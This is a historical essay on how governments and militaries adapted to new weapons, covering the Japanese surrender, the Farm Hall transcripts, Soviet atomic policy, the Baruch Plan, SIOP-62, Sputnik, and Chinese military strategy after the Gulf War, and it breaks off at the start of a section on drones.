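Early on 9 August a news agency told the government that the Soviet Union had declared war and was invading Japanese-controlled Manchuria, in north-east China. For the next six days Japan's leaders argued over the Potsdam Declaration, the Allies' 26 July demand for unconditional surrender. Most of the times below come from the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Japan's Struggle to End the War* (1946), which drew on interviews with Japanese officials.

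| Tokyo time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 August, about 4 a.m. | The government hears of the Soviet declaration of war |
| 10 a.m. | The six members of the Supreme War Council meet and split three to three |
| 11.02 a.m. | The second atomic bomb explodes over Nagasaki; the news reaches the council during its argument |
| By 8 p.m. | In the cabinet, nine ministers support the Allied terms, three want more conditions and three take positions in between |
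| 11.30 p.m. | The council meets in front of Emperor Hirohito |
| 10 August, about 3 a.m. | Hirohito decides to accept the terms if he can keep his position |
| 12 August, about 4 a.m. | Tokyo hears the American reply by radio: the emperor will be subject to the Allied commander |
| 13 August | The cabinet favours accepting the reply by 13 to 3 |
| 14 August, 10 a.m. | Hirohito calls a final conference and decides to accept |
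| 15 August, noon | Japanese radio broadcasts his recorded speech |

Both sides of the council wanted to protect the emperor's position. Anami and the two chiefs of staff also wanted Japan to avoid Allied occupation, disarm its own troops and try its own war criminals. No member changed his vote after the news from Nagasaki.

### The bomb or the Soviet declaration of war

Japan's surrender nine days after Hiroshima is the usual evidence that its leaders quickly grasped what the bomb meant. That evidence is much weaker if something else made them surrender.

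The historian Sadao Asada argues that the bomb was a greater shock than the Soviet attack because it struck Japan itself without warning, whereas the Soviet attack fell on Manchuria and the army had long thought it possible. On 8 August, before that attack, Hirohito told the foreign minister, Shigenori Togo, that the new weapon made it less and less possible to continue the war, and that he wanted it over as soon as possible. According to a Foreign Ministry account in the document collection *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005), Togo had already advised the cabinet to take the bomb as an occasion to accept the Potsdam terms. Two of the officials closest to the decision to surrender said after the war that the bomb alone would have been enough. The historian Richard Frank thinks the Soviet attack was significant but not decisive, because Hirohito made his decision before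 accurate reports from Manchuria had reached Tokyo.

Hasegawa argues the reverse. Japan had been asking Stalin to mediate a peace, and in his memoirs, Togo does not mention any proposal on 7 August to give up that plan. Straight after the cabinet meeting, he telegraphed his ambassador in Moscow to press for an answer. The War Council did not meet for three days after Hiroshima, but it met six hours after the news of the Soviet attack, which ended any hope of mediation. Wilson (2007) similarly argues in *The Winning Weapon?* that Japan could still hope for Soviet mediation or a costly American landing after Hiroshima, but that the Soviet invasion made both plans impossible.

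Hasegawa also disputes that the army expected the Soviet attack. One colonel on the General Staff warned in late July that it might come as early as 10 August. A colleague in a more influential department replied that Stalin was "not so stupid" as to attack so soon, and the army adopted the colleague's view. Toyoda later testified that the Soviet attack did more than the bombs to hasten the surrender. Hirohito's broadcast to the public mentioned a "new and most cruel bomb" and not the Soviet attack, but his message to the armed forces two days later did the opposite. He seems to have given each audience the reason most likely to persuade it.

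Hasegawa's argument from the three-day delay is weaker than it looks. Officials in Tokyo had no clear explanation of the explosion for the first sixteen hours, and from the afternoon of 7 August the cabinet was waiting for its investigators to report. Suzuki called for a meeting on 9 August once he had Nishina's report, before anyone in Tokyo knew about the Soviet attack. Officials had tried to arrange it sooner, but some military leaders had other commitments, which admittedly does not suggest much urgency. The telegram to Moscow is better evidence, because it shows that a minister who wanted peace was still following the old plan the day after Hiroshima, although he sent it before Nishina had reported.

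The Japanese government had only about eight hours, most of them at night, between confirming that the bomb was atomic and learning of the Soviet attack. Nobody can observe how it would have reacted to the confirmation alone. Kawabe, whom Hasegawa quotes, said the two shocks came so close together that he could not tell which was more decisive.

Participants' recollections do not settle the matter. Hasegawa suspects Koichi Kido, the emperor's closest adviser, of promoting a legend that Hirohito had saved the nation. The cabinet secretary, Hisatsune Sakomizu, gave conflicting times in his two memoirs. The navy minister, Mitsumasa Yonai, told a colleague on 12 August that the bombs and the Soviet attack were both "in a way a godsend". He wanted peace mainly because he feared unrest at home, and the government could now end the war without admitting to that fear.

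Frank still disagreed with Hasegawa in 2010, according to The Moscow Times. Hasegawa is probably right that the Soviet attack forced the decision, because it removed the alternative that even the peace party had preferred. But he and Asada disagree more about why leaders acted than about what they knew. On either account, the government was aware of the bomb by the evening of 8 August, though its understanding was uneven. Suzuki thought the bomb had made the planned battle pointless, but Anami did not. The surrender alone is poor evidence that Japan's leaders had understood the bomb.

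### The German physicists at Farm Hall

Ten German nuclear physicists heard the news of Hiroshima at Farm Hall, an English country house where the British had interned them in July and were secretly recording them. GHDI's *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall*, which covers 6 and 7 August, shows them going from disbelief to acceptance in a single evening.

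Shortly before dinner, a British officer told Otto Hahn, a co-discoverer of fission, that the BBC had reported an atomic bomb. Hahn was shattered and felt responsible for the deaths. At dinner his colleagues refused to believe the report. Heisenberg said "I don't believe a word of the whole thing", and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker doubted that the bomb had anything to do with uranium. Hahn had thought such a weapon was twenty years away.

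Heisenberg and his colleagues knew more about fission than almost anyone outside the Allied project, which probably made the news harder to believe. Physics Today's *Bomb Apologetics* explains that they had thought they were far ahead of the Allies. Their own difficulties therefore seemed a good guide to what was possible. Heisenberg remarked that an invention should surprise only people who have had nothing to do with it, and that their own surprise was "a bit odd" after five years of work.

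They accepted the news after hearing the official announcement at nine o'clock, about five hours after the White House released Truman's statement. Within minutes they were guessing how the Americans had done it. Paul Harteck suggested a hundred thousand mass spectrographs, instruments that separate atoms by weight, each producing perhaps a milligram of uranium-235 a day, for a total of 100 grams a day. One of the large American plants did use a version of this method.

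The physicists discussed the bomb's political consequences the same night. Weizsäcker expected the Americans to use it to put political pressure on Stalin rather than to attack him. He predicted peace until the Russians had their own bomb, and then war. He and Karl Wirtz thought the Russians would need at least ten years, but the Russians needed four, and no such war followed. On 6 August Heisenberg still thought a bomb needed about a ton of uranium-235, but by 14 August, when he lectured his colleagues on how the bomb worked, he had calculated a far smaller amount.

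The German physicists also began to revise their account of their wartime work. On the first evening, Weizsäcker said they had failed because they did not want to succeed, which Erich Bagge privately called absurd. Heisenberg recalled that evening that when an official asked him in 1944 whether the Americans could have a uranium bomb, he had answered no "with complete conviction". The next day he described telling an SS officer in July 1944 that an American bomb was absolutely possible. These may have been two separate conversations, but the second answer made him look much better after Hiroshima. The New York Review of Books notes that the British kept the transcripts of the physicists' conversations secret for nearly fifty years, so historians long had to rely on what the Germans chose to say later.

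### Stalin and the decree of 20 August

Stalin had known about the American project for years through his spies when Truman told him at the Potsdam conference, on 24 July, that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. After Hiroshima, Stalin discussed the bomb openly with the American ambassador, Averell Harriman. According to American records in Burr's collection, they talked on 8 August about its likely effect on Japan and the difficulty of making one, and Stalin disclosed that Soviet scientists were working on a bomb of their own.

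Stalin may have acted on the news even before that conversation. On 7 August he ordered the invasion of Manchuria to begin two days later, and Hasegawa believes he brought the date forward to enter the war before Japan could surrender. Asada objects that two weeks were too short for a race between Truman and Stalin, but Hasegawa defends the idea in *Tsuyoshi Hasegawa vs. Sadao Asada*.

On 20 August, fourteen days after Hiroshima, a Soviet decree created a special committee to direct all work on atomic energy. Beria chaired it, and its members included senior party officials and the physicists Igor Kurchatov and Pyotr Kapitsa. A new directorate under the committee would run the mines, laboratories and factories. The Soviet government had begun to adapt faster than any navy had responded to the ironclad or the dreadnought.

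The same step took nearly four years if counted from the autumn of 1941, when Soviet spies obtained the substance of the British MAUD report. Hiroshima gave Stalin proof that an enormously expensive weapon worked, which the spies could not provide. The war with Germany had also ended in May, freeing money and people, and Soviet teams had captured German uranium that, as Ord notes, later brought forward the first Soviet plutonium reactor by about a year. Stalin therefore had the resources to pursue such a weapon in August 1945, which he had lacked in 1942.

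### American opinion, 1945 and 1946

Most Americans knew about the bomb within a day, and they had less reason than the Japanese or the Germans to doubt Truman's statement. On 12 August the government released the Smyth report, which gave the public a detailed account of work that had been secret a week earlier but left out the most sensitive engineering.

The Gallup organisation interviewed Americans between 10 and 15 August and asked whether they approved or disapproved of using the new atomic bomb on Japanese cities. Eighty-five per cent approved, 10 per cent disapproved and 5 per cent had no opinion. In September it asked whether the development of the bomb was a good or a bad thing, and 69 per cent called it good and 17 per cent bad. Later that autumn a poll by Elmo Roper for *Fortune* magazine offered four views of how the United States had used the bomb:

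| View | Share |
|---|---|
| The United States should not have used any atomic bombs | 4.5% |
| It should have dropped one on an unpopulated area first, and bombed a city only if Japan still did not surrender | 13.8% |
| It should have used the two bombs on cities, as it did | 53.5% |
| It should have quickly used many more before Japan had a chance to surrender | 22.7% |
| Don't know | 5.5% |

These polls show that people knew about the bomb and had opinions on it, but they give little evidence of how well people understood it. The *Fortune* answers suggest a common misunderstanding. Nearly a quarter of Americans wished their country had quickly dropped many more bombs, although it had no more to drop at the time. They could hardly have known this, because the size of the stockpile was secret.

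The Social Science Research Council, an American body that supports academic research, sponsored a more thorough study in 1946. Interviewers questioned national samples in June and August, before and after the United States tested two atomic bombs on a fleet of old ships at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Nearly everyone had heard of the bomb, but public understanding of it was only partial. Most people said they did not worry much about it, and many expected the United States to develop a defence before an enemy could use the bomb.

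The people in charge also had gaps in their knowledge. On 30 July General Groves, the head of the project, advised that troops could move into the area of an atomic explosion within half an hour. The historian Barton Bernstein, cited in Burr, sees this as a sign of how little officials understood the dangers. Truman wrote in his diary before the attack that the targets would be military. Bernstein and Frank think he either did not understand the bomb's power or was deceiving himself.

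Truman changed the rules for using the bomb soon after he learned what it had done. The original order let the air force drop further bombs as soon as they were ready, so the attack on Nagasaki did not need a new decision from him. On 8 August the war secretary, Henry Stimson, briefed him on the destruction in Hiroshima. On 10 August, four days after the Hiroshima bombing, Truman ordered the military not to drop another atomic bomb without his express permission.

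### Bernard Brodie and the purpose of armed forces

Bernard Brodie was known for his writing on naval strategy and had recently joined Yale University. According to Fred Kaplan's *The Wizards of Armageddon*, Brodie read the first newspaper report of Hiroshima and told his wife that everything he had written was obsolete. By 1 November 1945, 87 days after the explosion, he had set out his new view in a paper for Yale. He expanded it the next year in *The Absolute Weapon*, which he edited and wrote with four colleagues.

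Brodie argued that one to ten bombs could destroy any city in the world. He saw no adequate defence, because only a few aircraft or rockets would need to get through. A larger arsenal would not bring safety either, because if 2,000 bombs were enough to wreck an enemy's economy, a country with 6,000 would have little advantage over one with 2,000. He expected other countries to be able to make bombs in quantity within five to ten years, whatever the Americans kept secret.

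Brodie argued that victory would be worth little if the loser could still destroy the winner's cities. A country's best protection was to make certain it could strike back after an attack, so that nobody would see any point in attacking first. The main purpose of the American military establishment had been to win wars, he wrote, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them".

Frisch and Peierls had made the core of this argument in March 1940, when they advised the British government that the only effective reply to an atomic bomb would be to threaten retaliation with another. The five-year gap was mainly a result of secrecy, since most strategists could not have read their memorandum, and Brodie made the argument less than three months after the bomb became public.

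Others who had the same public information disagreed. Alexander de Seversky, a well-known advocate of air power who had visited Hiroshima, wrote in *Reader's Digest* in February 1946 that people were exaggerating the bomb's power. He blamed much of the destruction on flimsy Japanese buildings and thought the same bomb would have done far less harm in New York or Chicago. He had a point about the buildings, but he was judging a single early bomb, while Brodie was thinking about a world where several countries had thousands. The American armed forces had not yet reorganised around Brodie's idea when *The Absolute Weapon* came out.

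## From the first bombs to a nuclear doctrine, 1946 to 1960

Ten months after Hiroshima, the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs and put the technology under an international authority. It did not agree on a single plan for using the bombs until late 1960, more than fifteen years after Hiroshima, when it had many thousands of them.

### The Baruch Plan

Some American officials were thinking about international control before anyone had tested a bomb. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and the chemist James Conant advised the war secretary that other countries could catch up within four years, and that too much secrecy might start an arms race with the Soviet Union. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces how such ideas became official policy. The most detailed version was the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946, which Robert Oppenheimer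 and other consultants prepared for the State Department.

Oppenheimer's group did not believe that inspections alone would stop a government from secretly making bombs. They proposed a United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, that would own all uranium mining and refining and run every plant whose products could go into a weapon. Countries could still have nuclear power stations, which would run on "denatured" fuel supplied by the authority. Experts at the time wrongly believed that fuel could be altered so that nobody could make a bomb from it. The authority would spread its plants across several countries so that no single country would hold them all if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its own bombs and factories in stages.

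Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations, changed it first. On 14 June 1946, as Williams (2005) recounts, he told delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead". He wanted swift punishment for any country that broke the rules, with no Security Council veto to prevent it. He also wanted Soviet uranium surveyed at the start, before the United States gave up anything. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have learned Soviet secrets and then pulled out, having given up little.

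Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, the veto would stay, and each country would punish its own offenders. In December ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice ended it.

Zaidi and Dafoe think there were more than enough reasons for the plan to fail. The two governments distrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world, and by the middle of 1946 both were negotiating largely for propaganda. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of how writers on AI use this history, cites a study that attributes the Soviet refusal to a suspicion that the plan would make American dominance permanent. On either account, the failure is poor evidence that governments had misunderstood the bomb.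 Stalin had already ordered the development of a Soviet bomb, and he had good reason not to let the Americans inspect his uranium while only they had the bomb.

More surprisingly, the United States seriously considered giving up its monopoly on the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute this to fear of the bomb, a terrible war that had discredited ordinary politics, a wave of new international organisations and the prestige of the scientists. They warn that this is a single case and that the Soviet side is thinly documented. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, came round to the idea because he had found that having the bomb did not help him in negotiations with the Soviets.

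### Thirteen bombs

The United States had very few nuclear weapons to give up in 1946, according to yearly stockpile totals that the U.S. Department of Energy released in 1993.

| Year | Bombs | Total power (megatons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 |
| 1951 | 438 | 35.25 |
| 1952 | 841 | 49.95 |

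Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, a series compiled for a historical reference work, lists more bombs than the official series, with 32 in 1947 and 110 in 1948. The official numbers are probably better, but both series show a tiny arsenal that grew very fast after 1947.

The thirteen atomic bombs the United States had in 1947 had a combined power of 260,000 tons of TNT. The Allies had dropped about 2.7 million tons of bombs on Europe during the Second World War. An American planner in 1947 could therefore reasonably think of the atomic bomb as a very large ordinary bomb. He had enough of them to wreck about a dozen cities, and the Soviet Union had recently lost far more cities than that to the German army and kept fighting.

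The first war plans treated the bomb this way. Pincher, drawn up in 1946, combined a gradual build-up of forces and a blockade with an atomic air offensive from Britain against Soviet industry. Planners chose much the same kinds of target as in Germany and Japan, such as oil, transport and ball bearings. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans*, they knew too little about the Soviet Union to do more than generalise, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, never formally approved the plan.

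Later plans were more specific but no more realistic. Trojan, the plan in force in early 1949, called for 147 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities, according to Rocky Flats Facts' *America's Plans for War Against the Soviet Union, 1945-1950*. The United States had 50 bombs at the end of 1948. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon assessed the planned attack on the assumption that every bomb would arrive. The *Harmon Report* (1949) concluded that the attack would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but would not make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing into western Europe. The next plan, Offtackle, called for 220 bombs, and a study of it concluded that the air force could not carry it out in full.

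American planners of the early 1950s still expected an atomic attack to be only the opening of a long war. They forecast, in Holloway's summary, that the Allies would lose most of western Europe, hold Britain and North Africa, and eventually win through campaigns like those of 1944 and 1945. Bernard Brodie had been writing about a future in which several countries had thousands of bombs, while the planners had to work with the existing stockpile. At first, then, they disagreed with him partly because they were planning for an earlier period.

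### The Soviet test of 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949. American officials found out through luck and good preparation. On 3 September a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive dust on its filters. The detection system had raised 111 earlier alerts, all with natural causes. Laboratories spent nearly three weeks checking this one, and on 23 September Truman announced that an atomic explosion had taken place in the Soviet Union.

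The American government had known for years that a Soviet bomb was coming but was badly wrong about when. Records collected by Burr (2009) show that from 1947 onwards, intelligence estimates gave mid-1953 as the most probable date and mid-1950 as a remote possibility. The CIA repeated the 1953 estimate in a paper issued on 20 September 1949. That same day, Vannevar Bush and other experts reported to the air force on the evidence that the Soviet Union had already tested a bomb.

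Missing information only partly explains the mistake. CIA agents had obtained details of a plant in eastern Germany that made distilled calcium, which the Soviets needed to produce uranium metal, but the analysts who wrote the estimates did not use them. Those analysts were mainly interested in Soviet intentions and treated the nuclear question as secondary. The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Congress that the error was only "a few months". This was roughly true of the earliest date in the estimates, but the senators were more interested in the most probable date, which was wrong by nearly four years. Bush and Conant had done much better in 1944, when their guess of four years was about a year too short.

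Earlier estimates had put the Soviet bomb four years away, but within two weeks of Truman's announcement the air force was overestimating the threat. It reported in October that the Soviets could already bomb the north-western United States and return home. According to Burr, they had only a handful of deliverable weapons even at the end of 1951.

The Soviet test led to quick decisions about weapons. Oppenheimer chaired the scientific committee that unanimously advised against developing a hydrogen bomb, which would get much of its energy from fusing light nuclei and could be far more powerful than a fission bomb. Truman overruled the committee in January 1950, four months after announcing the Soviet test. Much later, the physicist Herbert York, who had worked on American nuclear weapons, drew on the committee's declassified report in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* and wrote that the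 committee had apparently been right. In April 1950, NSC 68, a government paper, called for a huge increase in military spending.

The first full hydrogen explosion, in November 1952, released about ten megatons, some 700 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb and slightly more than all 299 American bombs of 1950 combined. An explosion this large made the planners' comparison with ordinary bombing much harder to defend.

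### From massive retaliation to a single war plan

Eisenhower became president in January 1953 and wanted a defence that the country could afford for decades. His "New Look" policy relied on the threat of "massive retaliation", his administration's term for answering communist aggression in Europe or Asia with nuclear weapons (Cato Institute (2013)). In one sense this was the first American strategy built around the bomb. It also incorporated Brodie's view that the weapon's main use was to prevent war. But the policy did not specify how many weapons the United States would fire or which targets it would strike.

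The Strategic Air Command, the air force's long-range bomber force, largely settled those questions for itself. The historian David Alan Rosenberg established this in *The Origins of Overkill* (1983), using papers that the navy opened to researchers in 1981 and soon closed again. *The Creation of SIOP-62* (Burr, 2004) summarises his argument. Better intelligence kept adding Soviet sites to the target list, and the air force used the longer list to ask for more weapons. The army and navy had serious doubts but were too weak to stop it, so the process could continue even if no one believed that so much destruction was useful.

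Eisenhower had those doubts too. In November 1958 a committee briefed him on a war in which the United States dropped a weapon on every Soviet city of more than 25,000 people. He replied that there was a limit to the devastation people could endure, and asked which targets would paralyse the country most economically. In 1959 the navy argued that the power to destroy 100 to 200 Soviet population centres was enough to deter an attack, and that 45 submarines with Polaris missiles would come close to providing it. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the government judged this too risky.

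By 1960 several commands had nuclear weapons and were planning to hit the same places. That year the Defense Department created a joint staff to combine their plans, and put the head of the Strategic Air Command in charge of it. The staff produced the Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP-62. If the United States struck first, it would deliver more than 3,200 weapons to 1,060 targets in the Soviet Union, China and allied countries. If it had to retaliate with only the forces on high alert, it would deliver 1,706 weapons to 725 targets, including at least 130 cities.

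SIOP-62 assigned three weapons of 80 kilotons each to a city the size of Nagasaki, which a single bomb of about 22 kilotons had already destroyed. The planners' demand for certainty accounts for much of this excess. Suppose that one weapon has a 70 per cent chance of reaching and destroying its target. If each weapon succeeds or fails independently, the chance that at least one of n weapons succeeds is

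1 − 0.3ⁿ

which comes to 91 per cent for two weapons and just over 97 per cent for three. The 70 per cent is only an illustration, but Rosenberg's evidence suggests that the planners did want assurances as high as 97 per cent for the first 200 targets. Any other weapons that got through would explode over ruins, and their fallout would drift across neighbouring countries.

Burr cites estimates that the forces on alert would have killed 175 million people and the whole force 285 million. The National Security Archive's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) gives a lower count, which adds 104 million deaths in China. Planners generally counted blast damage but not fire damage, so their figures were probably too low. The commandant of the Marine Corps objected that the plan treated all the communist countries on its list alike, including any that stayed out of the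 war. Eisenhower said the plan frightened the devil out of him, but he approved it.

Rosenberg called SIOP-62 a technical triumph and also "an American Schlieffen Plan", after the rigid German war plan of 1914. Both descriptions seem fair. The armed forces had adapted thoroughly, with new missiles, a new command and a common plan, but they still planned to win a war by destroying as much as possible. The Kennedy administration asked for more options, but one insider described the next version as five choices for massive retaliation. The basic structure did not change until the late 1970s.

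### What Sputnik proved

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union put the first artificial satellite, Sputnik, into orbit. It was a metal sphere weighing 184 pounds (83 kilograms), and people around the world could pick up its radio signal. American institutions responded far faster than they had worked out a nuclear doctrine, driven, according to many accounts, by public panic.

Sputnik's launch proved that the Soviets had a rocket large and reliable enough to reach orbit, and therefore to cross an ocean, but not that they had a usable nuclear missile. A warhead also has to survive the heat of re-entering the atmosphere and come down near its target, which Sputnik did not have to do. One launch also did not show how many rockets the Soviets had. The rocket was already publicly known, because Moscow had announced a successful long-range test in August.

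Sputnik should not have surprised anyone who was paying attention. The United States and the Soviet Union had both promised to launch a satellite during the International Geophysical Year, a scientific programme running from July 1957 to December 1958, and the Soviets had repeated the promise several times. A historian quoted in American Heritage called Sputnik astonishing "only for the uninformed", a group that included much of Congress and the press. Eisenhower was better informed because American U-2 spy planes had been photographing the Soviet Union since July 1956, though he could not say so in public.

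On 9 October Eisenhower told reporters that the satellite had not raised his apprehensions by "one iota". The reporters were sceptical, and *Life* magazine soon published an article arguing for panic. But NASA's *Dwight D Eisenhower and a Nose Cone* notes that the furore took several days to build, while politicians and journalists worked out how to interpret the event. Early polls found little alarm and much admiration for the Soviet achievement. Many Americans were more worried about the crisis in Little Rock, Arkansas, over the admission of nine black students to a white high school.

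Concern grew in November, when Sputnik 2 carried a dog and weighed about half a ton, much closer to the weight of a warhead. On 6 December the first American attempt to launch a satellite failed when the rocket rose a few feet and exploded. According to American Heritage, a Gallup poll found that half of Americans thought the Soviets were in the lead. That was a reasonable opinion when the Soviets had two satellites in orbit and the United States had none, and it is hardly evidence of panic. But Congress, the press and some allies were alarmed. The United States Information Agency's *World Opinion and the Soviet Satellite* (1957), a quick survey from 17 October, concluded that American prestige had suffered a severe blow. The popular story mostly attributes the reaction of politicians and editors to the whole country.

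### Why agencies came faster than doctrine

It is tempting to conclude that Americans took Sputnik more seriously than the bomb. The dates suggest a different explanation.

| Event | Response | Time after the event |
|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima | Atomic Energy Act signed, 1 August 1946 | 360 days |
| Hiroshima | Single war plan approved, late 1960 | More than 15 years |
| Sputnik | Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) created, 7 February 1958 | 126 days |
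| Sputnik | Act creating NASA signed, 29 July 1958 | 298 days |
| Sputnik | National Defense Education Act signed, 2 September 1958 | 333 days |
| Sputnik | NASA opens, 1 October 1958 | 362 days |

Within a year of Hiroshima, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which set up a civilian commission to run the nuclear programme. The government was only a little slower to create an agency after the bomb than after Sputnik. Doctrine took much longer because it required existing organisations to change their purpose.

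ARPA, which funded advanced military research, and NASA brought new money and new jobs. NASA was also built around an older aeronautics agency and on satellite programmes that had started before Sputnik. The education act, which paid for student loans and for teaching in science and languages, took nothing away from the military. The navy's plan for a limited deterrent, by contrast, would have taken targets, bombers and money from the Strategic Air Command, whose leaders had made their careers in the bombing of Germany and Japan. Horowitz's idea of adoption capacity applies here. He rated the atomic bomb as organisationally easy to adopt, which was true of it as a weapon, but the air force adopted it so easily because it could go on thinking about bombing much as before.

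Secrecy made the problem worse. Anyone with a suitable radio could hear Sputnik, and opponents in Congress could use it to embarrass the president. But Burr found no mention in print of the SIOP, the US nuclear war plan, before December 1973, so for thirteen years neither voters nor most of Congress could object to it. War planners also had no results to learn from, because nobody could find out whether a nuclear war plan worked without fighting a nuclear war. By contrast, when an American rocket failed in December 1957, its engineers knew within seconds, and the United States had a satellite in orbit eight weeks later.

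The planners' problem also kept changing. An officer who had worked out a sensible use for thirteen fission bombs in 1947 would have had to start again with the hydrogen bomb, and again with long-range missiles. This excuses some of the delay before the mid-1950s, but it does less to explain SIOP-62, because by then the president could see that the plan was excessive.

### The dispute over the nuclear revolution

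All this assumes that Brodie was right and the planners were slow to catch up. Later scholars, including Robert Jervis and Kenneth Waltz, developed his argument into the theory of the nuclear revolution. H-Diplo's *Roundtable XXIII-11* describes it as the mainstream view among scholars of international relations for decades. The theory holds that if two countries can each destroy the other even after a surprise attack, neither can win a war, so both should feel fairly secure and have much less reason to race for more weapons, compete for allies or fight over territory.

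Keir Lieber and Daryl Press point out in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020) that nuclear powers never behaved like this. Vieluf (2021), in *Review*, describes their puzzle as why intense competition continued if nuclear weapons deter so well. Lieber and Press answer that a stalemate is hard to reach and can be lost. A rival may find a way to locate and destroy a government's weapons before they can be fired, so a prudent government keeps building and looking for an advantage. On this view, American planners understood the bomb quite well and were not slow to learn, while Brodie and his successors expected too much of it.

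A reply in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, also called *The myth of the nuclear revolution* (2021), objects that Lieber and Press treat nuclear weapons as essentially like conventional ones. Nuclear weapons can end civilisation, and two countries that threaten each other with them share the risk of destruction whichever has more. Defenders of the theory also answer that it describes what governments ought to conclude from the existence of the bomb. Jervis had criticised American strategy on these grounds for years. This answer reconciles the theory with the historical record, but it makes the theory very hard to refute, because every arms race can be treated as a mistake by the people running it.

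The years before 1960 are a weak test of the theory, which applies when both sides can retaliate. For most of this period the Soviet Union could do the United States only limited harm. There was no stalemate yet in 1950, so American planners' hopes of winning then don't contradict the theory. The objection from Lieber and Press is stronger by 1960, because SIOP-62 included an option to strike first, as they would expect of a government that thought nuclear advantage still mattered.

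Yet Rosenberg's account of how the plan came about does not fit well either with explanations that attribute the competition to the calculations of prudent governments. President Eisenhower had asked for a smaller attack, but he could not get his own armed forces to plan for one, even though he was a former general with eight years in office and understood what the weapons would do.

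## Precision weapons and drones, 1991 to 2026

Armies used guided bombs and, later, small drones in wars that foreign officers could follow on television or online. Other countries therefore had far more evidence about these weapons than anyone had about nuclear war plans.

### Guided bombs over Iraq

In January 1991 a US-led coalition began bombing Iraq, which had invaded Kuwait the previous August. Six weeks later it had defeated the Iraqi army. During the war, television audiences watched footage from American aircraft of guided bombs hitting individual buildings. These bombs steer themselves as they fall, for example towards a spot that an aircraft marks with a laser.

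Fewer than one in ten of the bombs that coalition aircraft dropped were guided, and the rest of the campaign was ordinary bombing on a huge scale. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, reported that the daily weight of American bombs was about 85 per cent of the daily average that the United States dropped on Germany and Japan in the Second World War.

GAO's auditors also checked a claim by the Pentagon and its contractors that one laser-guided bomb could destroy one target. They found that aircraft had delivered an average of 11 tons of guided munitions, the weight of eleven 2,000-pound bombs, and 44 tons of unguided munitions on each target destroyed. These averages don't show how often the bombs missed, because a single target could be an airfield or a factory with many buildings. But GAO concluded in *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) that many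 post-war claims about the most sophisticated weapons were overstated, misleading or impossible to verify.

Air force supporters were furious. *GAO Launches a Dud*, an Air & Space Forces Magazine editorial on an earlier summary of the same study, said it was "difficult to imagine worse military advice". Five years after the war, Americans with access to the combat records still disagreed about how well the weapons had worked.

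### China's strategy of January 1993

The Chinese army had much less information but reached its conclusions sooner. In early March 1991, days after the fighting stopped, the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that commands China's armed forces, began an army-wide study of the war. In *Shifts in Warfare and Party Unity*, Fravel (2018) uses Chinese officers' memoirs and speeches to reconstruct what followed. The commission concluded that high technology had become decisive, that China's next war would probably look like this one, and that China was badly unprepared for it. In June its chairman, Jiang Zemin, said, "We really do lag far behind in weapons and equipment."

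China had decided in 1988 to prepare for limited wars near its borders, but had not worked out how to fight them or with what forces. Jiang settled both questions on 13 January 1993, when he announced new strategic guidelines. The armed forces were to prepare for local wars under "high-technology conditions", with highly mobile naval, air and missile units.

The strategy was adopted less than two years after the Gulf War, and Fravel attributes much of that delay to politics. The killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989 had split the party leadership, and the army was busy investigating its officers' loyalty. The split ended in October 1992, when a party congress backed Deng Xiaoping's economic reforms and a new commission took over. The commission adopted the strategy about three months later.

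China had also been slow to act on the lessons of the Arab-Israeli War of 1973, which showed how fast and destructive tank warfare had become. From 1974 the veteran commander Su Yu argued that China could no longer plan to retreat and lure invading Soviet forces deep into the country. The army dropped that plan only in September 1980, after Deng had defeated his rival for the leadership. In both cases, senior officers understood the foreign war well before the party was united enough to act on what they had learned.

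Chinese leaders considered their region safer than ever in 1993, so a new threat does not explain that year's decision. The collapse of the Soviet Union may be part of the explanation. *China's Post-Cold War Challenges and the Birth of its Current Military Strategy* (Lai, 2016) places the January meeting in the context of both that collapse and the Gulf War. Losing its main enemy probably made it easier for China to prepare for a different kind of war. But the army had begun studying the Gulf War nine months before the Soviet Union ceased to exist.

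Changing the forces themselves took decades. The army did not issue its new rules for joint operations by land, sea and air forces until January 1999. It cut 700,000 soldiers in two rounds, starting in 1997 and 2003. In December 2013 Xi Jinping still complained that the army had not fundamentally solved the problem of commanding joint operations. The reorganisation meant to solve it began in November 2015, almost 23 years after Jiang's speech.

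If GAO's findings had come out in time, they would hardly have changed China's decision, because Chinese leaders only had to see that American weapons were far better than their own. That was true even if destroying a target took eleven tons of guided bombs.

### Cheap precision in Ukraine

For years only a few rich armed forces could afford precision weapons. Drones have now made them available to almost anyone (Meduza, *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine*, 2026). Azerbaijan gave an early public demonstration in autumn 2020, when it fought Armenian forces over Nagorno-Karabakh. It destroyed tanks, guns and air-defence systems with Turkish TB2 drones and Israeli drones that crash into their targets, and it published videos of the strikes.

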